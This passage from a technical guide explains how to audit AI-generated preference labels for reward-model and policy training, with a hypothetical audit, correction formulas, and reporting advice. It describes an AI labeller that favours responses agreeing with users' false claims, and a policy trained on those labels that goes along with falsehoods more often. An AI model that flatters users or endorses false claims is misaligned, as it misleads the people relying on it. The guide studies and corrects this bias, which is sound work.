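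Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge saves the most money but creates the most serious overlap between labeller and evaluator. If the judge is the labeller or a closely related model, it will favour a policy that has learned the judge's own preferences, so a high win rate will be weak evidence that people prefer the policy's outputs. An unrelated judge is better, but it still needs to be checked against human judgments. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three AI judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' overall preference 75.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 50.0%. A majority vote of the three models matched it 69.2% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone.

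A larger panel may not help either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 AI judges with human raters in eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Combining judges moved the result towards the models' shared preference, not the human one. Most of the gap between models and people disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

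A judge that usually agrees with people can still favor one policy when people find the two equally good. Suppose people prefer the AI-trained policy's response in half of the pairs and the other policy's response in the rest. If the judge disagrees with them on 5% of the first group and 15% of the second, it matches people on 90% of all pairs but gives the AI-trained policy a win rate of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 55%.

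The developer can correct for this by having people judge a random sample of the same comparisons. If $w$ is the judge's reported win rate, $m$ is the share of the AI-trained policy's real wins that the judge misses, and $f$ is the share of its real losses that the judge counts as wins, then the corrected win rate is

$$\frac{w - f}{1 - f - m}$$

In the example, this gives (0.55 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 50%. The sample has to come from the policies under test, because the judge may make different errors on other models' responses. The sample also has to be fairly large. If people preferred the other policy's response in 100 of the sampled comparisons, the margin of error on $f$ would be about seven points, enough to move the corrected win rate by four or five points.

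## Deciding whether to use, repair or replace the labels

One failed check can change what the developer decides to do with the dataset, even when overall agreement looks good, as a hypothetical audit illustrates.

### An audit of 50,000 pairs

A developer has 50,000 AI-labelled pairs and draws 1,000 at random, one per prompt. Four annotators label each pair without seeing the AI label. The developer uses three annotators' labels to sort the pairs into easy and contested ones, and compares the AI labels with the fourth annotator's. For the human baseline, the developer compares the fourth annotator's labels with those of one of the other three, picked at random.

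The developer's guideline is to prefer responses that correct a user who is wrong, so the developer looks separately at 200 pairs in which one response agrees with the user's claim and the other disputes it.

| Pairs | Number | AI–human agreement | Human–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Three annotators agreed | 700 | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Three annotators split | 300 | 58.0% | 54.0% |
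| One response agrees with the user, the other disputes the claim | 200 | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| All others | 800 | 82.5% | 77.4% |

Overall agreement is 79%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points and a kappa of 0.58. The labeller matches the fourth annotator slightly more often than another human annotator does, on both easy and contested pairs, so by these figures alone it looks good enough to replace an annotator.

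The labeller does much worse on the 200 pairs about users' claims. The fourth annotator preferred the disputing response in 120 of them, and the labeller chose the agreeing response in 66 of those (55%). It made the opposite error in only 4 of the other 80 (5%). The error bias is therefore 50 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

The annotators could be the ones at fault, so two people who know the guideline adjudicate 276 pairs without seeing either label. They read all 70 disagreements about users' claims and random samples of the rest. Scaled up to the 1,000 pairs, their verdicts are:

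| Pairs | AI label right | Human label right |
|---|---|---|
| One response agrees, the other disputes | 67% | 88% |
| All others | 88% | 87% |
| All | 84% | 87% |

In 66 pairs, the labeller chose the agreeing response and the annotator chose the other one. The adjudicators side with the annotator on 54 of these, so most of these disagreements are the labeller's mistakes.

Finally, the developer trains a small policy on all 50,000 labels. Human evaluators prefer it to the starting model on 64% of 600 prompts. But on 200 prompts in which the user states something false, the policy goes along with the user 39% of the time, compared with 22% for the starting model. A second policy, trained without the roughly 10,000 pairs about users' claims, has a win rate of 62% and goes along with the user 24% of the time. Leaving those pairs out lowers the win rate by only two percentage points and avoids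 most of the increase in going along with false statements, though the developer should repeat both runs to check that these differences aren't due to chance.

Judging by overall agreement alone, the developer would have used the whole set. The better decision is to use 40,000 labels now and hold back the other 10,000. Different results would have led to different decisions:

| Alternative result | Decision |
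|---|---|
| The adjudicators side with the labeller on most of the 66 pairs | Use the whole set and correct the annotators' instructions |
| The errors on the 200 pairs run equally in both directions | Probably use the whole set, since the errors add noise but don't teach flattery |
| The adjudicators can't agree on the 200 pairs | Settle the guideline before relabelling anything |
| The labeller is well below the annotators in most groups | Replace the labeller |

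Dropping the 10,000 pairs costs the least, but the policy then gets hardly any training in how to correct a user and stays close to the starting model's 22%. The developer needs better labels to improve on that.

### Sending selected pairs to people

In this audit, the developer already knows which labels to doubt, because most of the AI labeller's mistakes are among the 7,000 pairs, out of 10,000, in which it chose the agreeing response. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cost of $1.30 per human label, so having people relabel those 7,000 pairs would cost about $9,100.

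When the weak spot is unknown, a routing method can choose which pairs to send to people. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers started with MultiPref, which has both human and GPT-4 labels. They mixed the two kinds of label in different ways to make many versions of the dataset, trained a reward model on each, and scored the models on the benchmark RewardBench. They then fitted a quadratic regression that predicts a model's score from the number of human-labelled pairs with certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. This let them estimate the scores of new mixes without training on them, and pick the mix with the highest estimate.

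The mix with human labels on about 37% of pairs scored higher than MultiPref with human labels on every pair. The researchers found similar patterns on other datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly reports that models were more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding.

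This is good evidence that a developer can do without many human labels, but the 37% won't apply to a newer labeller. The method also needs a set of pairs with both human and AI labels before it can route anything. It optimizes for benchmark score, and the *RewardBench 2* experiments showed that a higher score may have little effect on the policy.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, needed far fewer human labels. Their method works in rounds:

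1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how far the reward model scores the labelled winner above the loser. A negative gap means that the reward model contradicts a label it was trained on.
3. They flip the labels with the most negative gaps and send the next ones to people.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with large positive gaps. Then they rank the pairs again.

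With human labels on 6% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped little. The researchers then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the starting model. The policies' win rate was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels, 58.1% with the corrected labels and 55.7% with "human" labels on every pair.

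However, Xu and colleagues had altered those "human" labels. They had trained a reward model on the original labels and flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of the HH-RLHF set. This made the labels more consistent, and probably easier for another reward model to learn. The 89.6% therefore overstates how well the method would reproduce real annotators' choices.

The method would also miss most of the errors in the invented audit, because it flags labels that break the labeller's usual pattern, and this labeller usually favours agreement. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour agreement and would give many of the wrong labels a large positive gap.

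Other models can reveal such errors if they don't share them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, score each pair by the error they expect in its AI label:

$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability that the labeller gives to one response, and $\hat\mu$ is the average probability from several other models. If the labeller gives 0.9 and the others average 0.4, the score is 0.49. If they all give 0.5, the score is 0.25, so a confident label that differs from the other models' average takes priority over an uncertain one. If they all give 0.9 to a response because it is flattering, the score is only 0.09 and a person probably won't review the pair.

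Ding and colleagues combine this score with weights that favour people whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly. With true labels on 20% of comparisons, their policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. But the training experiments used simulated personas, so real annotators' inconsistency didn't affect the result.

*HyPAC* (2026) routes items between a fast model, a reasoning model and people to keep the overall error rate below a chosen limit at the lowest cost. In the invented audit, a limit of 20% would require no human labels, because the AI labels are wrong on 16% of pairs. A developer who uses this kind of method should set a separate limit for each group that matters.

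### Mixing human and AI labels

Simply combining human and AI labels has not worked well. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant, and evaluators preferred the policy trained on both in 48% of direct comparisons. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the new policy's responses.

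Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and synthetic pairs with a fixed budget of $13,000. They estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one for helpfulness, so even spending 95% of the budget on human labels gives 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones. They tried human/synthetic budget splits from 95/5 to 99/1 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, no mixture clearly beat the better of the two sources alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summaries, the mixtures had win rates of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for the best synthetic set.

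The two sources differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, and an AI judge scored the results, so this is weak evidence about mixing labels on the same pairs. Neither study tried using human labels only where the AI labels were known to be wrong, as the developer in the audit would. Banerjee and colleagues leave using small amounts of targeted human data to future work.

Their results also suggest that developers should audit a source of human labels before using it to replace AI labels. Policies trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, did worse than the untrained model in all three cases, whereas those trained on HelpSteer3, where annotators followed explicit guidelines, kept improving as the budget grew.

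### Rewriting the labeller's instructions

It's cheaper to tell the labeller to prefer a polite correction when the user is wrong and run it again. The developer might try 20 versions of this instruction on the 200 audited pairs and keep the one with the highest agreement. But that agreement figure would be too high. Even if all 20 versions had a true agreement rate of 65%, each measured rate would have a standard error of 3.4 points. The best of 20 independent results would then average about 71%, an apparent gain of six points from luck. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because the versions label the same pairs and make many of the same mistakes.

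Reading the errors and revising the prompt to fix them adds to the problem, since the new wording may suit those pairs and few others. The developer therefore needs a fresh test set that nobody looks at until the prompt is final. *Poli-Bias* (2026) revised its judge's prompt on 20 pairs, held back another 179 until the prompt was final, and then scored those once. (Its annotators had seen an earlier judge's assessments, so the labels weren't fully independent.) *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) used 540 items for tuning and 108 for the final check. With 108 items, an agreement figure near 80% has a margin of error of seven or eight points. If the developer revises the prompt again after a disappointing result, the fresh set has become a tuning set, and the next version needs a new test set.

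Worked examples in the prompt can also bias the labeller. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the balance of "yes" and "no" examples shown to an AI judge that assessed answers to questions. When most examples were "yes", the judge accepted far more answers than people did, and its agreement with people did not improve. On one benchmark, this inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 points. The same proportion of "no" examples had no such effect. The researchers didn't test comparisons between two responses, but the developer should still include examples in which the user is right, and test the new labeller on such pairs too. Otherwise it may learn to favour any response that disputes the user.

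Combining repeated answers from the labeller is not a reliable repair either. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 reasoned judgments per pair, agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness in the reasoning.

### Correcting an average

Sometimes the developer needs an accurate average and not accurate labels, for example to find out how often people would prefer the agreeing response in the 10,000 pairs about users' claims. The AI labels put the share at 70%, which is clearly too high. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects such an estimate with a small human-labelled sample. For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as

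$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share according to the AI labels and $m$ is the number of pairs that people checked. For each checked pair, $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the AI labeller chose the agreeing response and 0 otherwise, and $Y_j$ is the same for the human annotator. In the 200 checked pairs, the labeller chose the agreeing response 142 times (71%) and the annotator 80 times (40%), so the correction is 31 percentage points and the estimate is 70 − 31 = 39%.

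The variance of this estimate is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs with only an AI label, $p$ is the AI labeller's share, $d$ is the share of pairs on which the labeller and the human disagree, and $b$ is the labeller's bias. With $d$ = 0.35 and $b$ = 0.31, the margin of error is 7.0 points, slightly worse than the 6.8 points from using the 200 human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the AI labels less weight when they are inaccurate. On the other 800 pairs, where the labeller disagrees with people 17.5% of the time, the method helps more. If those errors have no lean, it can estimate a share near 50% as precisely as about 1,100 human labels would.

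The method can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few human labels, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labelled items. That is still far too few to measure a lean precisely.

None of this repairs the training labels. The 31-point correction implies that a net 3,100 or so labels should change from the agreeing response to the disputing one, but it doesn't identify which ones. If the developer flipped 3,100 of the 7,000 labels that favor the agreeing response at random, more than half of the flips would probably go against the annotators, who contradicted only 66 of the 142 such labels in the sample.

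A training loss is also an average, though, so a developer can correct it similarly. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) calculates the DPO loss on a large AI-labelled set and uses a smaller human-labelled set to adjust it for bias, without changing the individual AI labels. The correction is only as good as the human sample, and 200 pairs are unlikely to capture everything a policy might learn from 10,000.

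### When to repeat the audit

An agreement figure applies to one labeller, with one set of instructions, on one kind of response. The developer should repeat the audit after changing the labelling model or its instructions, and after adding prompts on new topics or in new languages. A company can also update a hosted model without changing its name. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly so that no model could change during their experiments.

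The developer should also check again after collecting new pairs from the trained policy, since its responses may be harder to rank. Comparing the old and new responses for length, formatting and refusals is a quick way to spot a change, but the labeller may be less accurate even if the averages are similar.

The repeat audit can be smaller than the original. If agreement falls from 79% to 70%, a random sample of 300 new pairs has about an 86% chance of showing a significant drop. Only about 60 of those pairs would concern users' claims, so the developer should add more pairs about them. When a new Claude model came out during the work on *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the researchers checked their judge on another 21 responses. A sample that small can reveal a judge that has stopped working, but even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%.

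### What to report

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) is a good example of how to report agreement. It compares DeepSeek and Claude as judges on 3,000 responses. One researcher labelled all 252 responses on which the two disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. The paper also reports that DeepSeek erred towards rejecting answers that the human accepted, and Claude towards accepting answers that the human rejected.

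Readers also need to check which model an agreement figure describes. Banerjee and colleagues report that their evaluation judge, gpt-oss-20b, matched two human annotators on 72% and 76% of 50 helpfulness comparisons, while the annotators matched each other on 80%. A different model, Qwen-3-32B, produced the training labels, and the same table gives only its consistency with itself, which was 91.9%. That figure doesn't show whether its labels agree with human judgements, because a labeller that always preferred flattery would also be very consistent.

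The documentation of an AI-labelled dataset should let an outsider work out what its agreement figure covers. It should give:

- the labelling model's version, its full instructions, the date of labelling and how the developer dealt with response order
- how the developer drew the checked pairs, how many prompts they came from and which pairs the developer left out
- who the annotators were, what they saw, how many labelled each pair and whether they could call a tie
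- the counts behind every percentage, with margins of error and human–human agreement on the same pairs
- agreement for each important group, and the direction of the errors
- how many versions of the instructions the developer tried, and whether the reported figure comes from pairs that played no part in choosing among them
- what the adjudicators found, including on pairs where the human and AI labels agreed
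- the results of any training run, and which policy wrote the responses that people checked.

The most useful addition is a file with the checked pairs and every annotator's label, as far as privacy allows. Outsiders can then recalculate the figures and test for biases that the developer did not think to look for.
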